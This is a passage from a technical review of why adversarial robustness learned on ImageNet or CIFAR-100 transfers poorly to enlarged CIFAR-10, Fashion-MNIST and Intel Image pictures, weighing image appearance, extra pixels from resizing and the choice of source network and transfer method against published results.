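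On unfamiliar classes, the network therefore lost about a tenth of its clean accuracy and more than a third of its robust accuracy. Enlargement did not cause this loss. However, the experiment does not completely separate the effect of new classes from that of new images, because pictures of new things also contain shapes and textures the network has not seen. The two halves may also differ in difficulty.

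In the same study, a representation learned from all of CIFAR-100 gave 17.70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is higher than the 15.86% for the transfer between halves, but CIFAR-10 is an easier problem, on which direct adversarial training reached 45.84%. The transfer between halves kept 63% of the robust accuracy achieved by training on the target classes, while the transfer to CIFAR-10 kept 39%. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that robustness transfers better between similar distributions with similar numbers of classes.

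New classes alone do not explain the collapse. The ImageNet network lost little robustness on the unfamiliar scene categories of Intel Image, and robustness fell much less in transfer between the halves of CIFAR-100 than in transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10.

### A bound based on the distance between collections

If distribution shift reduces robustness, a measure of the shift might limit the reduction. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved such a limit. Instead of robust accuracy at a fixed budget, they use average robustness, the average distance from an image to the nearest one that the classifier gets wrong:

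Rob(h, D) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ min over x′ with h(x′) ≠ y of d(x, x′) ]

Here h is the classifier, D is a distribution of labelled images and d measures distance, for example with the L∞ or L2 norm. An image that h already misclassifies contributes zero.

They measure the shift by the conditional Wasserstein distance. To compute it, one pairs the images of each class in D with images of the same class in another distribution D′, choosing the pairs so that the average distance within them is as small as possible. Averaging the result over the classes gives cwd(D, D′). Their theorem is

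|Rob(h, D) − Rob(h, D′)| ≤ cwd(D, D′)

The reason is the triangle inequality. Suppose an image is 3 units from its nearest error and 1 unit from its partner in the other collection. The partner is then at most 1 + 3 = 4 units from the same error, so its own nearest error is at most 4 units away. The partner's nearest error is also at least 2 units away, because otherwise the first image would have an error closer than 3 units. The robustness of two partners therefore differs by at most the distance between them, and averaging over the pairs gives the theorem.

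The theorem fits a case like CIFAR-10 and a class-balanced sample of CINIC-10, where the same classifier is used on both collections and both have the same ten classes in equal proportions. It does not fit the transfer from ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST, because the pairing requires the same classes in the same proportions, and ImageNet has a thousand classes while Fashion-MNIST has ten different ones. Transfer also replaces the classifier. Even if the images and classes stayed the same and the distance was zero, a new linear layer's boundaries could lie closer to the images, making them easier to attack.

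The bound would be too loose to help anyway. Two photographs of different dogs usually differ by a large part of the brightness range in at least one pixel, so their L∞ distance is many times larger than 1/255. A bound that large allows robustness to vanish but, like the bound in Lemma 1, does not imply any loss.

Sehwag and colleagues also found that an obvious difference between two image collections can be harmless. A network with only four convolutional layers could tell computer-generated images from real ones with almost 100% accuracy, yet adding generated images to the training set improved robust accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images by up to 7.5 points. A difference between the new images and the pretraining images is therefore a weak explanation until someone identifies which difference matters.

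### Fashion-MNIST against CIFAR-10

Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are almost equally small. Both had the same input size in the ImageNet network, so the attacker could change the same number of input values by the same amount. Yet the AS score with that network was 3.4 times higher on Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10. With the CIFAR-100 network, it was 2.2 times higher. Something besides resolution must cause most of this difference.

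The difference in colour may help explain the loss of robustness. A Fashion-MNIST picture starts with only 784 values, all grey. If the attack comes after the grey channel is tripled, the attacker can add colour to a picture that had none. Each original grey value then corresponds to about 250 input values, compared with 64 for each CIFAR-10 value. The flat black background may also matter, since ImageNet photographs seldom have one.

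Neither feature makes robustness impossible. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, adversarially trained a network on Fashion-MNIST and obtained 65.3% robust accuracy. They used their procedure for handwritten digits, which allows L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, or about 76/255. The ImageNet network had 0% robust accuracy at 1/255. Even measured in L2, the attack on the purpose-trained network was almost five times larger, although its images have fewer pixels. The failure therefore lies in the combination of these pictures with the ImageNet representation.

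### How pixel values change achievable robustness

Ding and colleagues studied the related question of whether the look of a dataset's images changes the robustness that training can achieve. In their simple mathematical example, each image has d values drawn uniformly from the range 0 to 1 and belongs to one of two classes. In the first version of the problem, the class depends on whether the first value exceeds 1/2. In the second, it depends on whether the average of all the values does. A perfect classifier exists for both versions.

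In the first version, an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε succeeds only on images whose first value lies within ε of 1/2, which are a share 2ε of all images. In the second version, the attacker can move the average by ε by moving every value by ε. When d is large, nearly all averages lie close to 1/2, so the attack succeeds on a share of at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). For CIFAR-10-sized images and a budget of 8/255, these shares are about 6% and at least 92%. A one-to-one rearrangement of the images turns one problem into the other, so equal clean accuracy can come with very different robustness.

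Their experiments on CIFAR-10 point the same way. They altered each pixel value x by a saturation formula:

x̂ = sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

At p = 2 the image is unchanged, and larger values of p push every pixel towards 0 or 1. For example, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16. The objects remain recognisable. For adversarially trained networks, raising p from 2 to 16 increased robust accuracy from 43.2% to 79.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. At p = 1, which pulls pixels towards mid-grey, robust accuracy was 33.0%. Brightening or darkening the images also changed robust accuracy considerably.

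The effect was similar on Fashion-MNIST. When Ding and colleagues used an edge detector to reduce the garment images to black-and-white outlines, robust accuracy rose from 65.3% to 86.6%, although the outlines contain less information.

Ding and colleagues tested two possible reasons why saturation affects robustness. The first is that an attacker can change saturated images less, because a pixel at 0 can only become brighter and one at 1 can only become darker. But the differences in robustness remained when the attack could go beyond the valid range. The second is that saturation moves the classes further apart. Greater distance between classes was associated with higher robustness, but not consistently. Smoothed handwritten digits remained less robust than black-and-white digits scaled to the same distance between classes.

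All these networks were trained on the altered images, so the results measure how robust a network can become on one dataset, not how much robustness it keeps from training on another. They do show that changing pixel values alone can shift robust accuracy by tens of percentage points. They also make a simple explanation of the Fashion-MNIST results less plausible, because nearly black backgrounds should improve robustness if they act like saturation.

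### Statistics stored in the network

Some of the mismatch may arise in the batch normalisation layers. During training, they record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each signal h, and afterwards they output (h − μ)/σ, up to a learned rescaling. If μ and σ come from ImageNet, images that look very different from ImageNet's can produce signals outside the range that the later layers were trained on.

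Updating the statistics to suit the new images can create a different problem by amplifying perturbations. Suppose a filter for fine texture has a σ of 2 on ImageNet photographs but 0.2 on smooth, enlarged pictures. A perturbation that moves h by 0.4 would move the normalised signal by 0.2 with the old statistics and by 2 with the new ones. Nern and colleagues froze the pretrained weights but do not state whether they also fixed these statistics.

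Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TWINS*, tested whether keeping ImageNet's normalisation statistics helps during adversarial fine-tuning. They began with a robust ImageNet network and sent half of each batch of perturbed images through a copy that kept the original statistics, and the other half through a copy that used the statistics of the new images. The two copies shared all their weights outside the normalisation layers. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, robust accuracy was 49.8% on CIFAR-10 and 26.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 48.5% and 23.5% for ordinary adversarial fine-tuning.

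Replacing the ImageNet statistics with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gave worse results, so the stored values are useful. Adapting the ImageNet statistics to the new images for one epoch before training lowered robust accuracy by about one percentage point on both CIFAR datasets. However, even with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the method still beat ordinary adversarial fine-tuning on some datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to larger and steadier training steps, so the statistics explain only part of the improvement.

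Effects of one to three points are far too small to explain the collapse on CIFAR-10. But they may understate the role of the statistics in linear probing, because a frozen representation can't compensate for unsuitable statistics the way fine-tuned weights can.

### Contrast and flat areas

The evidence is stronger for contrast. Fog and reduced contrast were among the most damaging changes in Li and colleagues' tests, probably because an attack of fixed size removes a larger share of a small brightness difference. If a cat differs from its background by 40 steps of brightness, an attacker with a budget of 8 steps can shift each toward the other, leaving a difference of 24. If the contrast is half as strong, the same attack reduces a difference of 20 to 4.

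*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) compares networks trained on the same images at different contrast levels. Their clean accuracy was roughly equal, but at a perturbation budget of 2/255 the low-contrast network trailed the others by 7 to 8 points. Too much contrast also reduced robustness at larger budgets. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) includes examples of low-contrast pictures whose class appears to change, even to human viewers, under very large perturbations that leave high-contrast pictures recognisable.

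Low contrast within small areas may explain Fashion-MNIST's high AS score better than low overall contrast, because its bright garments stand out clearly against black. On an enlarged picture, a filter in the first layer often covers a nearly uniform patch, where a change of a single step is a larger part of the total variation. Fashion-MNIST's background is also flat even before enlargement. This would account for the observed order of the three datasets, with Intel Image least affected and Fashion-MNIST most, and it agrees with the harm done by blur. It remains a conjecture, since Nern and colleagues did not measure local contrast.

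The CIFAR-100 network is the main obstacle to any explanation based on appearance alone. It was also trained on colour photographs, and its training classes included no clothing, whereas ImageNet has classes for sandals, running shoes and purses. Fashion-MNIST images should therefore have differed from CIFAR-100 images at least as much as from ImageNet images. Yet robustness transferred to Fashion-MNIST from the CIFAR-100 network and not from the ImageNet network. The two networks were trained differently, but they also received the Fashion-MNIST images at very different sizes, 32 pixels wide for the CIFAR-100 network and 256 for the ImageNet network.

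## Second explanation: enlarging the images gives the attacker more pixels

An attacker who alters a CIFAR-10 image after it is enlarged can change 196,608 values separately, instead of 3,072, and can add fine patterns that no enlarged picture would contain. According to this explanation, the ImageNet network lost its robustness because resizing gave the attacker more freedom, while the CIFAR-100 network kept much of its robustness because it received small images at or near their native size.

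The AS scores Nern and colleagues measured fit this idea. The table compares them with the number of input values the ImageNet network received for each value in the original image.

| Images | Input values per original value | AS score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | usually 1 or fewer | 1.27 |
| Intel Image | 2.9 | 2.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 15.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | about 250 | 53.2 |

The more redundant a collection's input values were, the further an attack could move the features. But there were only four collections, and the most redundant ones also look least like ImageNet photographs, so the first explanation predicts the same order.

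### Comparing budgets across input sizes

An L∞ perturbation that uses its whole budget ε on every one of n values has an L2 length of ε√n. For the two attacks in the experiment, this gives

8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74 (CIFAR-100 network, 32 × 32 pixels)

1/255 × √196,608 ≈ 1.74 (ImageNet network, 256 × 256 pixels)

Because the two lengths are equal, it is tempting to conclude that the attacks are equally strong, but enlargement also moves the images themselves apart. If software copies every pixel into an 8 × 8 block, each difference between two images occurs 64 times instead of once, so the L2 distance between them grows by a factor of 8. The L∞ distance stays the same, because copying does not change the largest difference. (Bilinear interpolation stretches L2 distances by somewhat less, since it blends neighbouring pixels.)

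For example, two CIFAR-10 pictures that are 10 units apart in L2 are 80 units apart after copying. An attack of length 1.74 is 17% of the first distance but only 2% of the second. In L∞, the distance between the pictures is unchanged and the attack shrinks from 8 steps to 1. Relative to the distances between images, the attack on the ImageNet network was therefore one eighth as large in either norm, yet that network still did much worse on CIFAR-10 than the CIFAR-100 network did.

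A larger perturbation budget therefore cannot explain the loss of robustness. If the extra pixels matter, it must be because they let the attacker perturb the image in directions that were unavailable at its original size.

### Attacks before and after resizing

Suppose an attacker changes each value in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1/255 at its native resolution, and software then enlarges the image by copying each pixel into an 8 × 8 block. The perturbation is then uniform within each block and still at most 1/255 per value. An attacker who works on the enlarged image could produce the same perturbation with the same budget, and could also change pixels within a block in different directions. At the same L∞ budget, the best attack after resizing is therefore always at least as harmful as the best attack before it. This also holds for bilinear interpolation, because a weighted average of changes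 no larger than 1/255 cannot exceed 1/255.

The 64 values in a block can vary in 64 independent directions. One direction shifts the whole block equally, and the other 63 are patterns that sum to zero within it. An attacker who works on the original image cannot use those 63 patterns, which account for 193,536 of the 196,608 directions across the enlarged image, or 98.4%.

These patterns could affect a network through filters that detect fine edges. The weights of such a filter typically sum to about zero, so it doesn't respond to flat areas. If the filter lies wholly inside one block, an attack before resizing can't change its response, because the block stays flat. An attack after resizing can raise the pixels under positive weights and lower those under negative ones. If the absolute values of the weights sum to 10, changing each pixel by 1/255 moves the response from 0 to 10/255. That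 would be a small addition to the filter's strong response to a photograph of fur, but on a flat block it is the entire response, and later layers may treat it as texture.

Nern and colleagues probably attacked the images after resizing them, though they do not say so outright. They give the constant pixel blocks and the increase in input resolution as reasons for their small budget, and neither would be a good reason if the attacker could change only the original 3,072 values. They also used the attack library Foolbox, and software usually resizes images while loading them, before passing them to such a library. If the attack came before resizing, the extra pixels cannot have caused the loss of robustness, because the attacker had no access to them.

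### The same images attacked at two sizes

The most direct evidence on attack placement comes from a different task. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked a system that distinguishes images from a familiar dataset, CIFAR-100, from images from an unfamiliar one, CIFAR-10. The system uses a large vision transformer pretrained on many photographs and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The network takes 384 × 384 pixel inputs, so resizing enlarges each image twelvefold per side and gives it 144 times as many values.

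The system calculates an unfamiliarity score from the network's features z. It describes the features of each CIFAR-100 class k as a cloud with centre μₖ and gives all the clouds the same shape, described by a covariance matrix Σ. It then finds the smallest Mahalanobis distance from the image to any cloud:

MDₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

This distance gives more weight to directions in which the clouds are narrow. A second version, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to all CIFAR-100 images.

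Fort measures detection quality by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Perfect detection gives 100% and guessing gives 50%.

Fort altered only the CIFAR-10 images, to make them seem familiar. The attack took 30 small steps that followed the sign of the gradient. One version changed the enlarged image. The other calculated the gradient through the resizing step and changed the original 32 × 32 image. Both versions had an L∞ budget of 1/255.

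| Score | AUROC without attack | Attack before resizing | Attack after resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 93.11% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 90.13% | 71.84% |

With the ordinary Mahalanobis score, the attack before resizing lowered AUROC by about 5 points, while the attack after resizing lowered it by almost 57, to 41.33%. That is worse than guessing, which means the score tended to rate the altered CIFAR-10 images as more familiar than real CIFAR-100 images.

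Both versions used the same network, images and L∞ budget, so differences in image appearance or training cannot explain the gap. The total size of the attack cannot explain it either, because an attack of 1/255 on the original image grows with the image, and both attacks have an L2 limit of about 2.6 at the network's input. The attack on the enlarged image did more harm because it could use more directions. Fine-tuning had accustomed the network to enlarged CIFAR images, but this evidently did not protect it.

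The extra pixels helped the attacker more on the ordinary score, where the gap between the two attacks was 52 points, than on the relative score, where it was 18. Input size alone doesn't reliably predict the damage. When Fort attacked a version of the network with 224 × 224 inputs, the ordinary score fell less than it had at 384 pixels (42 points instead of 57), but the relative score fell slightly more (27 instead of 25).

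The experiment also differs from the ImageNet transfer in two important ways. Fort's network had no adversarial training, whereas the ImageNet network had learned to resist fine patterns, at least on photographs. Fort's attacker also tried to lower a distance score rather than change a predicted class. A better attack on the small images might have narrowed the gap. Fort's plot of the two attacks uses only 32 altered images, while the results at 384 pixels are identical to those from a test with 128 images. With so few images, the AUROC could easily be off by several points, but not by 50.

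### Why more input values can help an attacker

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, explain the advantage through the network's gradients. Their simplest example is a single neuron that adds up d input values, each multiplied by a weight wᵢ. An attacker with an L∞ budget moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so the output moves by

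ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Training usually starts with random weights of about 1/√d in size, which keeps the output from growing with the number of inputs. The sum then contains d terms of about 1/√d each, so the attack moves the output by roughly ε√d. √d is about 55 for 3,072 values and about 443 for 196,608. Random noise of the same size as the attack would move the output by about ε with either number of values, because most of its contributions cancel.

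For a whole network, a small L∞ attack raises the loss by approximately

ΔL ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

where ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradients over all input values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, before training, this sum grows in proportion to √d in a wide range of networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof does not cover residual networks, a family that includes both networks in the transfer experiment.

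They then tested whether the effect persists after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained separate convolutional networks for each size, including the original, all with the same number of weights. Clean accuracy did not depend on the size, but after ordinary training the gradients still grew with √d and the larger inputs were easier to attack.

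Adversarial training weakened this dependence and, when strong enough, removed it. The networks then reached about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every size, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels. But clean accuracy began to fall at about the point where the dependence disappeared.

The √d rule partly explains the results of the transfer experiment. It predicts that harm depends on ε√d, which is 1.74 for both attacks, so a budget of 1/255 at 256 pixels should be about as harmful as 8/255 at 32 pixels, despite being eight times smaller. But if the two attacks were equally harmful, the rule cannot explain why the ImageNet network did so much worse than the CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10. It also cannot explain why the ImageNet network stayed robust on Intel Image, since those pictures also had 196,608 input values.

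Perhaps more relevantly, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradients were larger on test images than on training images, and that this gap also grew with √d. They suggest that networks may return to something like their untrained gradients away from the training images. If so, adversarial training on ImageNet might suppress the effect of input size for ordinary photographs, including Intel Image's, but not for enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures. Image appearance and input size would then jointly cause the loss of robustness. This is speculative, because their test images came from the same collection as the training images and differed from them much less than the images in a transfer do.

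### Directions in which the images never vary

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) starts from the images instead. An image's ambient dimension is the number of values it contains. The intrinsic dimension of a collection of images is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. CIFAR-10 has an ambient dimension of 3,072, and three estimation methods put its intrinsic dimension between 9 and 32.

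Haldar and colleagues call a small change to an image on-manifold if it follows the ways real images vary, and so produces another plausible image. An off-manifold change produces an image the dataset would never contain, such as one with faint speckle on a blank background. Ordinary training does little to make a network behave well on such images, because the training set has no examples of them. Enlarging images by copying each pixel into a block adds only off-manifold directions, because every real image is still uniform within each block.

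Haldar and colleagues analysed this mathematically for a two-layer, two-class network trained to convergence in the ordinary way. As the gap between the two dimensions grows, the L∞ size sufficient for an off-manifold attack to fool the network shrinks towards zero, while the sufficient L2 size levels off. Both can happen because an attacker can spread a fixed L2 length s over n values by changing each one by only s/√n.

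In one experiment, they added a border of uniform grey pixels to MNIST, which consists of 28 × 28 pictures of handwritten digits. The border contains no information and leaves the distances between images unchanged, but networks trained on the padded pictures were easier to fool with an L∞ attack. The same happened with Fashion-MNIST. The border gave the attacker more pixels, although the digits and garments stayed the same size.

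They also trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The number of values per image rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the images' intrinsic dimension rose only from 21 to 23. The networks reached about 99% accuracy at all three sizes, but those trained on larger images were more vulnerable to attack.

None of these networks had adversarial training. Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training closes the gap, because the perturbed training images spread out in every direction around the originals. This could explain why the ImageNet network resists fine patterns on photographs. But it was trained only on images close to ImageNet photographs, and enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures may be far from those. In an enlarged CIFAR-10 picture, the object itself consists of nearly flat areas. Photographs also contain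 some of these areas, such as clear sky, but they rarely determine the class.

### Extra pixels need not make the task harder

Despite these results, it may still be possible to classify large images robustly. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) describes a thought experiment with "big MNIST", in which every pixel of a digit becomes a b × b block of identical pixels. Without adversarial training, a classifier for big MNIST was far easier to attack than one for the original digits. But enlargement only rescales the best robustness a classifier could achieve. If every classifier for the big images is vulnerable to attacks of size bε with some probability, then every classifier for the original images is vulnerable to attacks of size ε with the same probability.

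A classifier can undo the copying by averaging each block back into one pixel and passing the small image to a network trained for that size. Averaging reduces the L2 length of any perturbation by a factor of at least b, so the L2 budgets differ by that factor. The L∞ budget stays the same because the average of several changes is never larger than the largest of them.

The CIFAR-100 network could be converted in this way by adding an averaging step in front of it. It would then accept CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels by copying each pixel. An attacker who changed the enlarged values by at most 8/255 would change each average by at most 8/255, and could have made the same change directly to the small image. The robust accuracy would therefore be the same at both sizes, even though the attacker could alter 64 times as many values in the enlarged image.

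Extra pixels thus help an attacker only against a network that responds to differences within the blocks. An ImageNet network has to respond to them, because in real photographs these differences make up the texture of fur, leaves and fabric.

### Networks trained separately for each size

Copied pixels and grey borders are artificial ways to enlarge an image. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested larger images that contain real detail. They shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, using three collections: vegetable seeds, food, and computer-generated pictures that the network had to match to one of ten image generators. For each collection and size, they trained four kinds of network in four ways, including adversarial training. This produced 192 networks, each trained on a single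 image size.

They then searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool each network on each image. Their main measure is the mean squared error (MSE) at which 90% of attacks succeed, where MSE is the average of the squared changes to all values. For the most robust network at each size, this error was about 6 to more than 20 times lower at 400 pixels than at 64.

MSE is an average per value, so it does not measure the total size of the attack, which is √(n · MSE) in L2 for an image with n values. For the most robust networks, the table gives both the typical change per value (the square root of the MSE) and the total L2 length.

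| Collection | Typical change per value, 64 pixels | Typical change per value, 400 pixels | Total L2, 64 pixels | Total L2, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated pictures | 2.1/255 | 0.4/255 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

At 400 pixels, the attacker needed a much smaller change to each value but a larger total L2 length. If the necessary L2 length had stayed constant, as the √d rule suggests, the change per value would have fallen by a factor of 6.25. It fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8. The larger images were therefore easier to attack per pixel, but by less than the rule predicts. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and the distribution of the images or in the design of neural networks.

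One kind of network in their study resembles a transfer by linear probing, since it combines a frozen CLIP image encoder with a small trained classifier. CLIP always receives 224 × 224 pixels, so 64-pixel images were enlarged and 400-pixel images were reduced. On the food pictures, without any defence, attacking the 64-pixel images took 6.5 times the MSE needed for the 400-pixel images. The description does not make clear whether the attack came before or after resizing. If it came before, the result supports the idea that having fewer pixels to adjust hinders the attacker. If it came after, the attacker had the same number of pixels in both cases and the enlarged images were harder to attack, which would count against the idea that enlargement makes images fragile. CLIP had no adversarial training, so in either case the result does not settle the question for a robust encoder.

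Earlier studies found that smaller images do not always make a network more robust. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) resized MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of house numbers to various sizes by bilinear interpolation and trained a network for each. Under most attacks, robustness first rose with input size and then fell. The exception was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small L2 perturbation. Performance on unperturbed images was also worse at very small sizes, so Sun and colleagues suspect that those networks overfit, meaning that they learn peculiarities of the training set.

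*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* reports a similar peak for CIFAR-100. Undefended networks for images at the original size of 32 pixels were more robust than those for 16 or 64 pixels under all four attacks tested. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks for the smallest images were almost always the most robust. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack was between 0 and 3.1% at every size, too low to show a trend.

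The peak probably reflects two opposing effects. Shrinking an image below its native resolution removes detail that the network needs, while enlarging it gives the attacker more pixels to change without adding detail. Only the second effect applies when CIFAR-10 images are enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels, so on this evidence robustness should fall.

### Applying this to a frozen network

The √d rule comes from weights that shrink as the number of inputs grows. A network trained for one image size can adapt its weights to that size, but linear probing uses the same frozen weights however large the images are. This limits how much of the evidence applies to the ImageNet network.

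The design of ResNets is another reason to be cautious about this explanation. They end by averaging each feature over all positions in the image. An image with four times as many positions gives the attacker four times as many places to disturb, but each counts only a quarter as much in the average. With fixed weights and a fixed L∞ budget, more pixels should therefore make little difference by themselves, although this is only approximate because the deeper layers combine information from large areas. The robustness on Intel Image also shows that 256 × 256 inputs are not enough to make the ImageNet network fragile.

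The comparison of attacks before and after resizing applies more directly. At the same L∞ budget, an attacker who works after resizing can always do at least as much harm as one who works before it, however the network was trained. How much more depends on how strongly the network reacts to fine patterns on flat or smooth areas. Fort found a very large advantage against an ordinary network. Adversarial training on ImageNet might have reduced this advantage, but only if its protection extends to enlarged pictures.

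When Nern and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images less, robust accuracy rose, as this explanation predicts. But a smaller enlargement also changes how the images appear to the network's filters, so either change could have caused the rise. Repeating Fort's comparison with the robust ImageNet network would separate the two effects. The attacker would still have a budget of 1/255 and the network would still receive enlarged CIFAR-10 images, but the attacker could change only the original 3,072 values. The extra pixels would be the main cause of the loss if robust accuracy rose most of the way to the clean accuracy of 92%, and would have little to do with it if robust accuracy stayed near 16%. Nern and colleagues do not report this test.

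## Third explanation: the source model and the transfer method decide

When Nern and colleagues froze a robust ImageNet network and fed it enlarged CIFAR-10 images, it lost much of its robustness. Shafahi and colleagues had earlier made almost the same transfer, but their classifier withstood a larger attack on more of the images. If a different source network or transfer method can prevent much of the loss, then neither the look of the images nor the extra pixels are enough to cause it by themselves.

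### A similar transfer with a smaller loss

Shafahi and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against L∞ perturbations of up to 5/255. They used "free" adversarial training, which needs less computation because it uses each gradient calculation both to strengthen the perturbation and to update the weights. They then froze the network, enlarged CIFAR images to 224 × 224 pixels and fitted a new linear layer on clean images. For comparison, they did the same with a normally trained ImageNet network, and also adversarially trained ResNet-50s from scratch on the enlarged CIFAR images.

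| Network | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 5/255 | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet network, frozen | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Robust ImageNet network, frozen | 22.66% | 15.21% |
| Adversarially trained on the enlarged images | 53.11% | 29.54% |

The frozen robust network reached 88.33% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.88% on CIFAR-100. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet was about 27% at the same budget, and Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the CIFAR-10 classifier kept most of this robustness. The comparison makes the transfer look better than it was, because always predicting the same class would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 0.1% of the time on ImageNet.

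The networks trained directly on the enlarged images are a fairer comparison. The transferred classifier reached 43% of their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100. In the same study, the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 at 32 × 32 pixels reached 39% by the same measure, with a budget of 8/255. In relative terms, the networks therefore lost no more robustness in the transfer from ImageNet to images enlarged sevenfold than in the transfer between two small-image datasets. This is the best evidence that the collapse is avoidable even with a frozen network.

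Several differences between the two experiments could explain why the network that Nern and colleagues used reached only 16% against an attack one fifth the size.

| | Shafahi and colleagues | Nern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source network | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 |
| Budget in ImageNet training | 5/255 | apparently 4/255 |
| Input size | 224 × 224 | 256 × 256 |
| Interpolation | unstated | unstated, but "constant pixel blocks" |
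| Attack before or after resizing | unstated | unstated |
| Training of the linear layer | 50 epochs | 10 epochs |
| PGD attack | 20 steps, 5/255 | 20 steps, 1/255 |
| Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 88.33% | 92% |
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 22.66% | 16% |

The input sizes are too similar to be a likely cause of the difference in results. Whether the images were attacked before or after enlargement could matter much more. If Shafahi and colleagues attacked the original images and Nern and colleagues attacked the enlarged ones, the extra pixels might explain the whole difference. If both attacked the enlarged images, the source network or its training probably explains most of it. Neither paper provides enough evidence to determine which explanation is correct.

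A comparison in which neither group enlarged the images suggests that source networks differ a lot. Both groups also transferred a frozen CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Their networks had nearly the same architecture and similar clean accuracy, 72% and 71%, but robust accuracy was 17.70% for Shafahi and colleagues and 42.2% for Nern and colleagues. Nern and colleagues may have used a weaker attack, which could explain some of the gap, but their source network was also more robust on CIFAR-100.

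### Fine-tuning restores part of the robustness

Training a robust network further on clean images usually makes it less robust. Shafahi and colleagues showed this by retraining a robust CIFAR network on clean images from the same dataset, starting with the last layer and adding earlier blocks one at a time. The network stayed robust when they retrained only the last layers, but its robustness dropped suddenly when they retrained more of it.

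Nern and colleagues found the opposite when they transferred their ImageNet network to small images. They compared linear probing, full fine-tuning, and linear probing followed by fine-tuning, all on clean images. The table gives robust accuracy, with the AS score after transfer in brackets.

| Source network and budget | Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Intel Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Probing | 15.8% (15.7) | 0% (53.2) | 85.3% (2.7) |
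| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fine-tuning | 38.4% (12.6) | 63.5% (9.0) | 85.8% (3.8) |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Probing, then fine-tuning | 44.5% (9.8) | 73.9% (5.1) | 85.9% (3.9) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Probing | 42.2% (0.98) | 56.2% (2.11) | 56.8% (1.05) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fine-tuning | 3.9% (8.93) | 40% (6.68) | 7.5% (6.86) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Probing, then fine-tuning | 1.4% (6.44) | 36% (4.27) | 27.1% (3.02) |

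On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 73.9%, although the pictures, their size and the attack budget stayed the same. The large, blocky pictures of garments evidently made the classifier fragile at 1/255 only in combination with the frozen ImageNet features.

Changing the linear layer alone helps much less. Nern and colleagues repeated the probing with a penalty on large weights, which shortened the longest row of W from 1.9 to 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.0 to 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST. The attack still did severe damage, raising the average loss by 3.57 instead of 4.14 on CIFAR-10 and by 7.3 instead of 9.4 on Fashion-MNIST.

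Shafahi and colleagues also replaced the linear layer on their frozen ImageNet network with a small network of several layers. With five hidden layers, even the classifier built on ordinary ImageNet features seemed to gain some robustness on CIFAR-100, as its accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 6.61%. But its accuracy fell back to 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. The extra layers had made the gradients too small for PGD to follow, but had not made the classifier more robust.

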